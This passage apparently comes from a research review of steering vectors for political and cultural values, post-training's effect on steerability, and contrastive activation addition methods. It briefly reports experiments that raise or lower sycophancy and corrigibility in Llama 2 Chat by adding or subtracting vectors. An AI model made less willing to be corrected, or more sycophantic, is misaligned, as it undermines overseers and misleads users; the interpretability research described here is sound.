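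Hu and colleagues therefore made separate vectors for four dimensions:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

Hu and colleagues used about 10,000 statements and eight open models. In Llama 3 8B, the activations for right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with those for left-leaning statements about liberty. They see this overlap as a confusion between left and right, but it also makes sense politically, since both kinds of statement favour freedom from the state. They report that the four vectors can be used to separate the concepts, identify the leaning of statements from new sources and change the leaning of generated text.

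With separate vectors, a researcher can try to produce combinations that a single left-right line rules out, such as left-wing economics with right-wing nationalism. The researcher can also measure whether steering on economics changes a model's answers about religion. If it does, the link comes from the model and not from the researcher mixing the two subjects in the training texts.

However, each dimension in this dataset has its own topics. The economic statements cover jobs, taxes and banking, for instance, while the civil ones cover guns and abortion. Two vectors could therefore differ simply because their topics differ. A stricter test would apply several dimensions to one topic. People can oppose immigration because it might lower wages or because they want to preserve a national culture, and the economic and diplomatic vectors should respond differently to these two arguments.

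### Political views in several languages

A political direction that consisted mainly of English words and phrases should not work in Turkish. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested this with the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place people on an economic axis and a social one. They first gave it to seven instruct models in 14 languages. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, but answers also varied with the language. In Aya Expanse 32B, 53 of the 91 language pairs differed significantly on the social axis, although the statements were translations of one another.

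Gurgurov and colleagues then steered one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B. For each attention head, they computed the difference between its mean activations on liberal and conservative English texts. They added the resulting vectors to the 256 heads that best distinguished the two kinds of text. This moved the model's English answers in the intended direction with all 11 prompt wordings. The same vectors also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

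They present these shifts as plots rather than as a single effect size, and some are hard to interpret because the model often gave unusable answers. At a steering strength of 25, liberal steering in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, and conservative steering in Romanian raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. When so many answers are missing, the model's position on the compass depends partly on which statements it still answers. Slovenian had hardly any unusable answers at this strength, so its result is better evidence that the direction isn't tied to English.

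Another possibility is that steering makes the model more or less likely to agree with statements in general. Adding the opposite of each statement to the test would rule this out, since a model with a consistent outlook should agree with one and disagree with the other.

### Chinese social values

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 12 values that it describes as rooted in Chinese culture, including harmony, the rule of law, patriotism and friendliness. The list is identical to the "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party promotes, so it may reflect official doctrine more than the priorities of ordinary Chinese people.

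The researchers took topics from the newspaper *People's Daily* and had a language model write dilemmas about them. Each dilemma has one option that upholds a value and one that conflicts with it. There are 14,400 dilemmas, each in Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. For each value, they computed the difference in means between the two kinds of option and added it to the layers where the two differed most.

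They tested Qwen3-8B and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but no base models. In their main comparison, steering raised agreement with the value-upholding option by an average of 5.87 points across the four models and four languages. The gains ranged from 0.34 points (Qwen2.5 32B in Japanese) to 19.85 (Mistral in Chinese). Most of the models started between 80 and 94 points, which left little room for improvement. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because one rival method's reported gain would bring Llama's score in Russian to 106 on what appears to be a 100-point scale.

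Xu and colleagues also found that vectors made from Chinese text improved the results in the other five languages, so the vectors encode more than the Chinese language. Topic is also an unlikely explanation, because both options belong to the same dilemma.

But the conflicting option also puts short-term or personal gain first, so the vectors may encode unselfishness, which most cultures approve of. This would explain why models that Xu and colleagues describe as trained mainly on English text already preferred the "Chinese" option before any steering. Researchers could test this by writing conflicting options that defend another respectable value, such as individual privacy against social harmony. If the vectors still pushed the model towards harmony, that would be better evidence that they encode a distinctive set of priorities.

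*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that single steering vectors bring out culturally specific knowledge across languages and tasks. But a vector can bring out facts about what people eat at a festival without making the model's answers favor tradition any more, so it isn't necessarily a value direction.

### Two axes of cultural values

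*Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026) starts from the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's values in more than 100 countries. Researchers often summarise its results on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival (a priority on security) to self-expression.

Dang and Masud turned ten of the survey's questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, a question about the importance of God became a choice about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They used 300 dilemmas to make steering vectors and the other 300 to test them. They used small instruct versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", and randomised the order of the options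 so that a preference for one letter wouldn't distort the results.

Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other, by 0.7 to 0.9 times as much. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, an extended version of the study, give averages of 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. They point out that countries' positions on the two axes are also correlated, at 0.47. That explains only part of the effect because, if the units are comparable, a country one step further along one axis is on average only about half a step further along the other.

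A shared style might account for the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the dilemmas, and it may have given the secular and self-expressive options the same modern, tolerant tone. Both vectors would then contain that tone. One could check this by having people rewrite all the options in a uniform style and measuring the link again.

The effects also varied by topic. In Qwen, steering along the survival–self-expression axis moved the answers about work towards self-expression (+0.15) and the answers about law towards survival (−0.22). A direction for a cultural outlook should move both the same way. The vectors don't represent particular countries either, because Dang and colleagues made them without mentioning any. At best, they can represent a country as a position on the two axes, which leaves out most of what distinguishes Vietnam from India.

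### Separating viewpoint from style

Researchers can control for topic by using opposing answers to the same question, and for language by making a vector in one language and testing it in another. Style is harder to control for, because people who disagree about politics often also write differently. For example, when Kim and colleagues steered their models to the left, the essays about gun control and climate change became much longer.

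*Persona Perspectives* (2026) prompts models to adopt a liberal or a conservative perspective and compares how they represent the same 10,000 common English words. Representations consistent with the persona appeared only past the midpoint of the model's depth. Differences in vocabulary can't explain this, but the instruction might, since the activations for later words could still carry some information about the label "liberal" or "conservative".

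A more thorough experiment would vary viewpoint and style independently. Researchers could collect liberal and conservative arguments on the same questions, each written as both a tweet and a legal brief. A viewpoint vector made only from the tweets should then separate the liberal briefs from the conservative ones. Adding it while a model writes a brief should change the brief's position without making it read like a tweet. A style vector of the same size, made from the difference between tweets and briefs, should change how the brief reads but not its position. Researchers could run the same test on base models, since it needs no instructions.

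## What does post-training do to the range of orientations?

Most of the political and cultural directions described so far came from instruct models, whose post-training favours some answers over others. Post-training might remove some of the base model's viewpoints, or it might keep them all and change only which one the model uses by default.

### A narrow default and a lost ability

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls these effects default collapse and steerability loss. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Steerability loss is reduced in-context steerability, the ability to adopt a perspective faithfully when the prompt asks for it.

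A narrow default can be harmless. An assistant that usually suggests recipes with meat is still useful to a vegan if it switches to vegan ones as soon as it learns about the user's diet. Tests with neutral prompts can't show whether it would switch, and most of the older evidence comes from such tests.

In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey answers from Japan, the United States and Germany, before and after post-training. They used Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions. The distance from the Japanese answers was 0.33 for the base version of Gemma 7B and 0.51 for the instruct version. The distance grew in every comparison except a personality questionnaire given to GPT-3. Base models weren't especially close to people either. The base version of Gemma was further from the Japanese answers than the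 American answers were, at 0.26.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and instruct versions of Qwen3 14B. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 groups per question, compared with 3.58 for the instruct model. The difference probably overstates the loss of distinct views, because the paper grouped answers by shared word pairs, so the same view in different words can count as a separate group.

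After post-training, a model's answers can be more alike even though each one covers more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that the base version of Llama 2 mostly answered contested questions with a yes or a no, while the chat version more often gave both sides in one reply. The chat version's replies were also more alike.

### Training a model towards one side

To find out whether post-training also reduces steerability, Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement and tested them along the way. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite poles of one of the six dimensions that Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures:

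| Dimension | Low pole | High pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question authority | Defer to authority |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Stay flexible | Plan and seek structure |
| Achievement | Care and quality of life | Competition and status |
| Long-term orientation | Past and present commitments | Future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restrain enjoyment | Enjoy life freely |

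Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each of the 12 poles, using a separate copy of the model for each pole and training method. All three models had supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the preferred answer. GPT-4.1 mini also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Llama 3.1 also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to score answers and the first is trained to get high scores. In this experiment, the preferences were set by the chosen pole, not by human raters.

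Dierking and colleagues call each starting model "base", but GPT-4.1 mini had already been through post-training. They identify the other two only as Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. Llama followed instructions well from the start, so it may also have been an instruct model. The experiment therefore measures the effect of further one-sided training, which may differ from the effect of the first post-training on a base model.

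The model answered each test question once with a neutral prompt, once with an instruction to follow the low pole and once with an instruction to follow the high pole. A question counted as steerable only if the model gave the requested answer under both instructions. A model that ignores the instructions scores 0, and one that answers at random scores about 25 per cent.

Before fine-tuning, Llama was steerable on 88 per cent of the questions. After three rounds of supervised fine-tuning, it chose the trained pole by default on almost every question and was steerable on only 0.9 per cent. Steerability had already fallen to 27 per cent after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. It also fell to about 1 per cent on questions about work and family, all of which Dierking and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

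DPO's effect on a model's default choices can be separate from its effect on steerability. At the mildest setting, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained pole almost every time by default but could still be steered on more than 80 per cent of questions. At the strongest setting, its default was about the same, but it could be steered on fewer than 25 per cent.

### The same models in free writing

The losses were much smaller when Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and asked Llama to explain its view in a few sentences. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 7, where 7 is fully on the side in question and 4 is neutral. Supervised fine-tuning moved the default rating from 4.00 to 6.09 towards the trained pole, even though it used only multiple-choice questions. This is good evidence that the training changed more than a habit of picking certain options.

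When the instruction was to take the opposite pole, the rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, but the replies still leaned towards that pole. At one checkpoint, the models were steerable on only 0.7 per cent of multiple-choice questions, yet their written answers to the same questions still favoured the requested pole on average (4.89). The figure of 0.9 per cent therefore means that the model had almost stopped choosing the opposing view in the format it was trained on, not that the view had nearly gone from the model.

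The results for RLHF are also mixed. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell faster when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weaker. In free writing, steerability fell with longer training, but the models with the weakest penalty were more steerable (5.38) than some with a much stronger one (4.31). More pressure from RLHF therefore does not always reduce steerability.

The multiple-choice scores are also less reliable for some trained models, because they compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, and these models gave very little probability to either. The result for supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on those models, since steerability was at most 0.9 per cent in the six copies that still put at least 80 per cent of their probability on the letters. The RLHF results are less secure, because most of the RLHF models put less than 40 per cent on the letters.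 Dierking and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### How a small difference in reward becomes a large one

RLHF usually maximises the following quantity for each prompt:

average reward − (1/β) · KL(new model ‖ base model)

KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones. The inverse temperature β sets how cheap it is to move away, so a large β means a weak penalty. If a model could set the probability of every answer freely, the best solution would be

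P_new(*y* | *x*) = P_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β·*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Post-training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

Suppose two views start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward than the other. Training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward view by e^(0.1·β). With β at 10, the odds become 2.72 to 1, and that view's probability rises to 73 per cent. With the same reward gap and β at 50, the odds become 148 to 1 and the probability rises to 99.3 per cent.

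The result also depends on the starting point. If the view the reward favours starts at 1 per cent, it reaches only 2.7 per cent with β at 10, and 60 per cent with β at 50. This fits the Llama results, where the default mostly stayed on the side the model had favoured before training when β was low, even if the reward favoured the other side.

Divided preferences can still produce a one-sided reward. Dierking and colleagues trained some of the scoring models on preferences in which a random 25 per cent of the labels favoured the minority's answer. These models still scored the majority's answer higher on most questions. With β at 1,000, Llama then chose the majority's side by default 93 per cent of the time, about the same as with unanimous labels (92 per cent). When the labels were split 55 to 45, the gaps between the two answers' scores were tiny, and Llama chose the majority's side 70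 per cent of the time.

The formula explains default collapse but not steerability loss, because it treats each prompt separately, and a request to argue for the opposite side is a different prompt from the neutral one. A model that could set its probabilities independently for each prompt would learn a one-sided answer to the neutral prompt without changing its answer to the other. Real networks use the same weights for both prompts, so a change made for one also affects the other. This effect depends on the network and the training data, which would explain why steerability loss varies so much more than default collapse does.

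### Cannot tell or will not say

A model could fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell but doesn't give that answer. Dierking and colleagues used a recognition test to separate these two cases. The model reads a description of one pole, a question and two answers, then picks the answer that matches the description. The instructions state that the task isn't about the model's own preference. A question counts as recognised if the model picks the right answer for both poles.

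These are the results for Llama, averaged over the 12 copies. The last column shows the effect of training the collapsed models further, on recognition questions alone:

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

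Recognition and steerability fell together, and the model no longer recognised most of the questions on which steering failed. Only a small share of failures were outright "won't" failures. A few updates of recognition training then restored both abilities, and most copies kept their trained default. In free writing, the models became slightly easier to steer than at the start (6.63 against 6.28), though one copy produced few usable answers.

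Dierking and colleagues do not conclude that the loss of recognition causes the loss of steerability. The recognition prompts look much like the steering prompts, so practice on one may help with the other. Some evidence also points against a tight link. Before training, Llama followed both instructions on more questions than it recognised, so passing the recognition test can't be a requirement for following an instruction.

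In a second experiment, Dierking and colleagues took political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree from Pew Research Center surveys, and trained a model towards one group at a time. Steerability fell from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent.

The "cannot tell" label may also be too strong. After choosing the individualist option through three rounds of training, a model may keep choosing it on similar two-answer questions, including recognition questions. It would then fail the recognition test even if its activations still distinguished the two poles. A linear probe on the collapsed models could check this.

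### Released models before and after instruction tuning

Real post-training combines many aims, so its effect could be milder than in a deliberately one-sided experiment. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the released base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The team collected more than 90 tasks in which people differ or many answers are valid. In many of them, the model sees some of one person's answers and has to predict the next. These tasks test a different kind of steerability from following an instruction, because the model has to work out the person's perspective from examples.

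Instruct models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. Two of those seven tested how well the models predict which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what instruct models are trained for. On ordinary tests of ability with examples in the prompt, the instruct models were better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2, so they can still learn from examples when a question has one right answer.

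How much range a model loses in post-training depends on the measure. When predicting an individual's answers to the World Values Survey, the instruct version of Gemma was nearly as accurate as the base version, at 40.4 per cent against 42.1 per cent. But the instruct model was far too confident in its predictions. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 22.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 points for the base model.

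*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes the base models as better at steering but poor at following instructions. In one test, the models had to produce 100 answers to an open task from a description alone. Fewer than 20 per cent of the base models' answers were valid, compared with over 70 per cent of the instruct models'. But the instruct versions of Gemma and Qwen repeated themselves so much that only about 5 per cent of their valid answers were distinct.

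### Training that keeps several views

With Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen and colleagues try to get the advantages of both. They train a base model on sequences that each contain a task description followed by many examples, such as one person's survey answers in random order. The model learns only from predicting the answers, not the description or the questions. It has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching the distribution of people's answers. For later answers, it does best by adjusting to what that person has already answered.

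On tasks from data sources not used in training, models tuned with Spectrum Tuning mostly matched their base models at predicting individuals and sometimes beat them. They were also better at reproducing the proportions of a population's answers. On GlobalOpinionQA, the mismatch for Gemma (0 would be perfect) was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 for the instruct model and 0.077 for the tuned model. Given a description, the tuned Gemma produced 40.5 distinct valid answers per 100, compared with 6.2 for the instruct version. In general ability, though, the tuned models were closer to base models than to instruct models.

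Dierking and colleagues propose a different remedy for developers who want to keep reward training. In stance-distribution matching, the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, for example half and half. Training subtracts a second penalty, (1/η) · KL(actual mix ‖ target mix), from the usual training objective. In the ideal solution, the mix of perspectives is a compromise between the target and what reward training alone would produce. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of the answers are the same as under ordinary reward training.

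In the earlier example, the favoured view got 99.3 per cent with β at 50. Adding an equal target with η set to 1 reduces its share to 52 per cent. Raising β further hardly changes this, because the odds can't exceed e^(0.1·η) to 1. With a larger η or a larger reward gap, the less favoured view could still become rare.

In practice, one language model decides which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another rates the answers on the seven-point scale. Dierking and colleagues tested this in two runs on a version of Llama 3 8B that had already had supervised fine-tuning:

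| Dimension with a reward | Probability of the rewarded pole | Dimension with a target mix | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 43% to 97% | Power distance | 0.58 to 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% to 91% | Individualism | 1.12 to 0.67 |

The method moved the second dimension towards its target, while the first collapsed as usual. The second run was less successful, partly because many questions about individualism also involve indulgence, and the reward pushed answers to those questions in one direction.

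To save samples, the method pools the answers to all relevant prompts and compares the total with the target. A model could therefore hit a 50/50 target by always deferring to teachers and always challenging managers. Dierking and colleagues also haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability, which a model may have with a narrow default or lack with a balanced one.

### Which stage changes a model's values?

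Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's value profile, and that preference training on widely used datasets changes it little. Preference data written to contrast values strongly could override that profile.

*Where do LLM values come from* followed Olmo 3 7B from the base model through each stage of post-training, using 43,960 questions that each set two of 265 values against each other. The ranking of the values changed most during supervised fine-tuning and preference training (DPO), and little during reinforcement learning, which for this model used only tasks with checkable answers. The two studies' results match for supervised fine-tuning but differ for preference training. The content of the preference data could explain the difference.

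Many of the values in Olmo's ranking also moved together. Fine-tuning raised values that an assistant often expresses by refusing a request, such as responsiveness to trauma, and DPO lowered them again. A shift in dozens of values may therefore be a single change in how readily the model refuses. Researchers who report that post-training has changed a model's values should check for this before treating the shift in each value as a separate change.

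### Removed, hidden or built?

The quick recovery after recognition training suggests that one-sided training hides a perspective more than it removes it. Spectrum Tuning provides similar evidence about ordinary post-training. Sorensen and colleagues applied their method to both base and instruct models, and the average mismatch with human answers was 0.069 in both cases, compared with 0.228 for the untreated instruct models. Starting from the instruct models produced only slightly fewer distinct valid answers. The 38,800 tuning sequences were enough to teach a good deal from scratch, but if ordinary post-training had destroyed much that was hard to relearn, the base models should have had a clearer advantage.

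*Alignment is Localized* (2025) provides similar evidence. Copying middle-layer activations from the instruct version of Llama 3.2 into its base model made the base model behave more like an aligned assistant, and a small part of those activations was enough for the full effect. A change confined to a few directions could leave most of the base model's other structure intact, but the experiment covered only one model family and part of one dataset.

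Some of the narrowness may come from pre-training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. When asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model came to prefer one image for each, though none of those images was in the training examples. Adding one example with the preferred image made that image much more common, but adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect. The model still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers, and it took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change that.

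Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences that the base model already has. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects among existing characters. But values may be easier to change than metaphors. Dierking and colleagues' training made models favour one pole of a dimension even when they had started out favouring the other, although it used hundreds of examples per dimension.

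The main evidence that post-training also builds structure comes from a 2026 probing study of 49 landmark United States Supreme Court cases. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each ruling rested on free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Base and instruct models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then received the facts of each case and a question about how the court should rule. The study trained linear probes to predict the five scores from the models' activations at the last token of the prompt.

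In the instruct models, probes trained on the real scores beat probes trained on shuffled scores more than 99 per cent of the time, except in Qwen 2.5 32B. In the base models, they did not consistently beat those trained on shuffled scores. The opposite would be expected if post-training only weakened structure that the base models already had, which the poorer fit of Qwen's instruct version to Schwartz's circle might suggest.

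However, 49 cases are very few for a probe with thousands of inputs, so a failure to find the principles is weak evidence that they are absent. Probing at the last token also favours instruct models. By that point, an instruct model is computing an answer about legal principles, while a base model may be computing some other continuation of the document. The base model could have represented the principles earlier, while processing the facts.

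Averaged over whole responses, the activations of the base version of Gemma 2 27B separated Lu and colleagues' roles almost as the instruct version's did. The legal study found no reliable structure in the same base model at the last token, but copying in activations from the instruct version was enough to make it name the relevant principles, so its later layers could evidently use the information once it was there. Running the legal probes on the words of each case in both versions would show whether post-training creates the distinctions or only makes them available when the model answers.

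## How is a value direction found and added to a running model?

In most steering experiments, researchers make a vector from contrasting texts and add it to the model's activations as it writes, though they can also copy activations from one model into another, as in the legal study. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) described the standard version of the vector method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They tested it mainly on chat versions of Llama 2, which are instruct models, and on behaviours such as sycophancy rather than values, but the same steps work for values.

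### From contrasting answers to a vector

The researcher starts with questions that each have two answer options, A and B, and makes two copies of each question. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that expresses the value, the other with the letter of the answer that doesn't. The copies are otherwise identical, so most of what the question itself contributes to the activations cancels out. The researcher runs both copies through the model, records the residual stream at the answer letter in one layer, and averages the differences:

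*v* = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ [*a*(*q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁺) − *a*(*q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ⁻)]

Here *N* is the number of questions, and *a*(*q*, *y*) is the activation when question *q* ends with answer *y*. The plus sign marks the answer that expresses the value. The answer can be a single letter because the model has already processed the text of both options. When Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after the letter, it typically justified that answer. The answer that expresses the value has to be A about as often as B, or the vector will partly encode the letter.

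Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for tradition and has two questions:

| Question | Activation, traditional answer | Activation, other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | (5, 6) | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Holidays | (4, 7) | (1, 2) | (3, 5) |
| Average | (4.5, 6.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | (3, 4) |

The two differences don't quite match because each question has its own peculiarities, so researchers average over many pairs. The average difference has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, *s* = (0.6, 0.8).

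Now the model reads a new prompt, and its activation in this layer is *h* = (4, −3). The projection onto the tradition direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. Steering with strength α replaces *h* with *h* + α*s*. If α is 5, the next layer receives (7, 1), whose projection is 5. The researcher repeats the addition for every token after the prompt. Subtracting the vector instead steers the model away from tradition.

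### Choosing a layer and a strength

Every layer has its own vector, so the researcher has to pick one. Panickssery and colleagues tested each vector by adding and subtracting it and measuring how far the answers to 50 new questions moved. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which has 32 layers, the effect was largest around layer 13 for all seven behaviours. The vector from layer 13 also worked when they added it to earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply when they added it at around layer 17. The model may already have used the information by that point.

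Abootorabi and colleagues chose the layer where the activations for value-laden and neutral answers were furthest apart and a linear probe distinguished them best. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, this was layer 15. This method takes less work because it requires no steering, but steering may work better in a different layer.

To choose a strength, researchers usually try several and stop before the text deteriorates. In the same base model, the share of value-laden answers peaked at strengths between about 15 and 20, then fell. These numbers are hard to compare across studies because researchers measure strength differently. Abootorabi and colleagues scale each vector to length 1 before multiplying it, while others measure strength in standard deviations or relative to the average length of the residual stream. The residual stream also gets longer from layer to layer, so the same addition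 has a relatively smaller effect in later layers.

### Testing on new questions

A vector should work on questions that the researcher didn't use to make it, and it should work in both directions. Panickssery and colleagues tested vectors on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat by measuring the average probability of the answer that matched each behaviour. For corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct or change it, the probability rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. For sycophancy, the probability fell from 0.63 to 0.56 when they subtracted the vector, but it also fell slightly, to 0.60, when they added it, so testing subtraction alone would have missed the problem.

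Multiple-choice results also need to be checked in free writing, since the vector comes from answer letters. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate written answers from the 7-billion-parameter chat model on a ten-point scale. Adding the sycophancy vector raised the score from 0.58 to 1.26, and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.26, though all three scores were low.

### Origins in 2023

Contrastive activation addition built on two earlier methods from the same year. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. It needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to make a vector. With this vector added, a model that would normally continue "I hate you because" with an insult wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) independently developed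 a similar method, described in *Inference-Time Intervention*, to make models more truthful.

| Method | Source of the vector | What it changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One pair of prompts | Residual stream in one layer | At the start of the prompt |
| Inference-time intervention | True and false answers | Output of selected attention heads | At every token of the answer |
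| Contrastive activation addition | Hundreds of paired answers | Residual stream in one layer | At every token after the prompt |

*Representation Engineering* (2023) named the wider field. It divides the work into reading concepts from a model's representations and controlling them, with honesty as its main example. Researchers have since proposed many refinements, but the basic method is still in use. For example, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps contrastive activation addition unchanged and studies how to choose its usable range.

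### Attention heads and linear probes

Li and colleagues worked with LLaMA 7B, a base model. They trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best head's probe was 83.3 per cent accurate on new examples, while many others did little better than chance. They therefore changed only the best heads, 48 of them in their main setting. For each selected head, they added

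α · σ · θ

where θ is the direction for truth in that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength. The addition is the same for every token, so a developer can write it permanently into the model's parameters, and the steered model then costs no more to run.

This experiment also compared several ways to choose the direction, each at its best strength. The score combines how often the answers are true with how often they are informative, so a model can't do well by always answering "I have no comment":

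| Intervention on LLaMA 7B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random direction | 31.2% |
| Direction from the linear probe | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |
| All heads instead of the best ones | 35.4% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on which direction is added. The probe's direction did worse than the difference in means, even though researchers train probes specifically to separate the two classes. This is possibly because a probe gives little weight to a number that varies a lot for unrelated reasons, even if the concept also changes that number. Adding the probe's direction then changes only part of what normally changes with the concept. So although Tam's probe separated the parties' tweets much better than a difference in means did, it wouldn't necessarily steer better.

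### Sparse features and optimised vectors

Sparse activation steering, one of the methods that Abootorabi and colleagues compared, is meant to reduce the mixing of concepts in a difference in means. It finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish the two kinds of answer and builds the steering vector from them. This requires an autoencoder trained for the model, which many models don't have, so Abootorabi and colleagues could test the method on only some of their models.

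Other methods start from the desired output. In optimisation steering, the researcher begins with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it step by step to minimise

−log P(value-laden answer) − log(1 − P(neutral answer))

where both probabilities come from the steered model. Bi-directional preference optimisation also trains the vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it randomly flips the vector's sign during training and swaps the preference to match. The finished vector should then work in both directions. A third method, COLD-Steer, estimates how the activations would change if the model took one small training step towards the value-laden answers, and adds that change without training the model. These are the methods whose effects on other values didn't follow Schwartz's circle.

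### Rotating instead of adding

In the worked example, adding the vector did two things. It turned the activation towards tradition, and it increased its length from 5 to about 7.1. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) argues for restoring the original length, since activations in the same layer tend to have similar lengths. Spherical steering does this by rotating the activation:

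*y* = *r* · (γ*s* + √(1 − γ²) · *u*)

Here *r* is the activation's original length, *u* is the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to *s*, and γ is the desired cosine similarity with *s*. When γ is 0.71, the activation (4, −3) becomes about (4.95, 0.71), which points the same way as (7, 1) but still has length 5.

Rotation gives every token's activation the same alignment with the value direction, whereas the alignment produced by adding a fixed vector depends on the activation's length. Adding a vector of length 5 to a perpendicular activation of length 5 raises the cosine similarity between the activation and the vector from 0 to 0.71. If the activation has length 50, the similarity rises only to 0.10.

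The drawback of keeping the length fixed is that the rest of the activation has to shrink. In the example, the part unrelated to tradition falls from 5 to about 3.5. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, suggest that this leaves less room for the information that keeps the text fluent. They tested seven models, six of them instruct models, on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes worked about as well when every activation had the same length, and length alone carried almost no information about these concepts. But when the rotation was strong, letting the activation grow by 20 per cent made the model predict ordinary text much better and hardly changed the steering effect. Activation lengths also varied far more in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen, so the argument for preserving length is weaker for some models.

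### Holding the topic constant

A value vector can easily pick up the topic of its source texts along with the value, as Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences promoting security and 100 opposing it. The supporting sentences were often about online, digital or financial matters, while the opposing ones were often about social policies. Only 3 words appeared in both sides' lists of the 25 most frequent content words. A vector made from these sentences would partly represent computers and banking.

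In Controlled Value Vector Activation, GPT-4o writes varied examples of people acting on a value, then rewrites each one to show the person doing the opposite, in the same situation and with the same sentence structure as far as possible. For example, a person who keeps a family recipe for a feast instead replaces it with something new for the same feast. For security, 17 of the 25 most frequent words were then the same in both sets of examples, including "family" and "financial". The words found only in the examples promoting security included "safe" and "peace". Vectors made from sentences without these controls steered the model less successfully.

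Jin and colleagues made 100 such pairs for each of Schwartz's ten values, trained a linear probe on them in every layer, and used the probe's direction as the steering vector. To interpret the vectors, they looked at which tokens each one made more likely. The achievement vector made "perseverance" more likely, and the hedonism vector did the same for "indulge". The security vector raised the likelihood of "security" but also of "Installing", so it may still carry some association with computers, although "Installing" could also relate to burglar alarms.

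### A gate and the smallest sufficient strength

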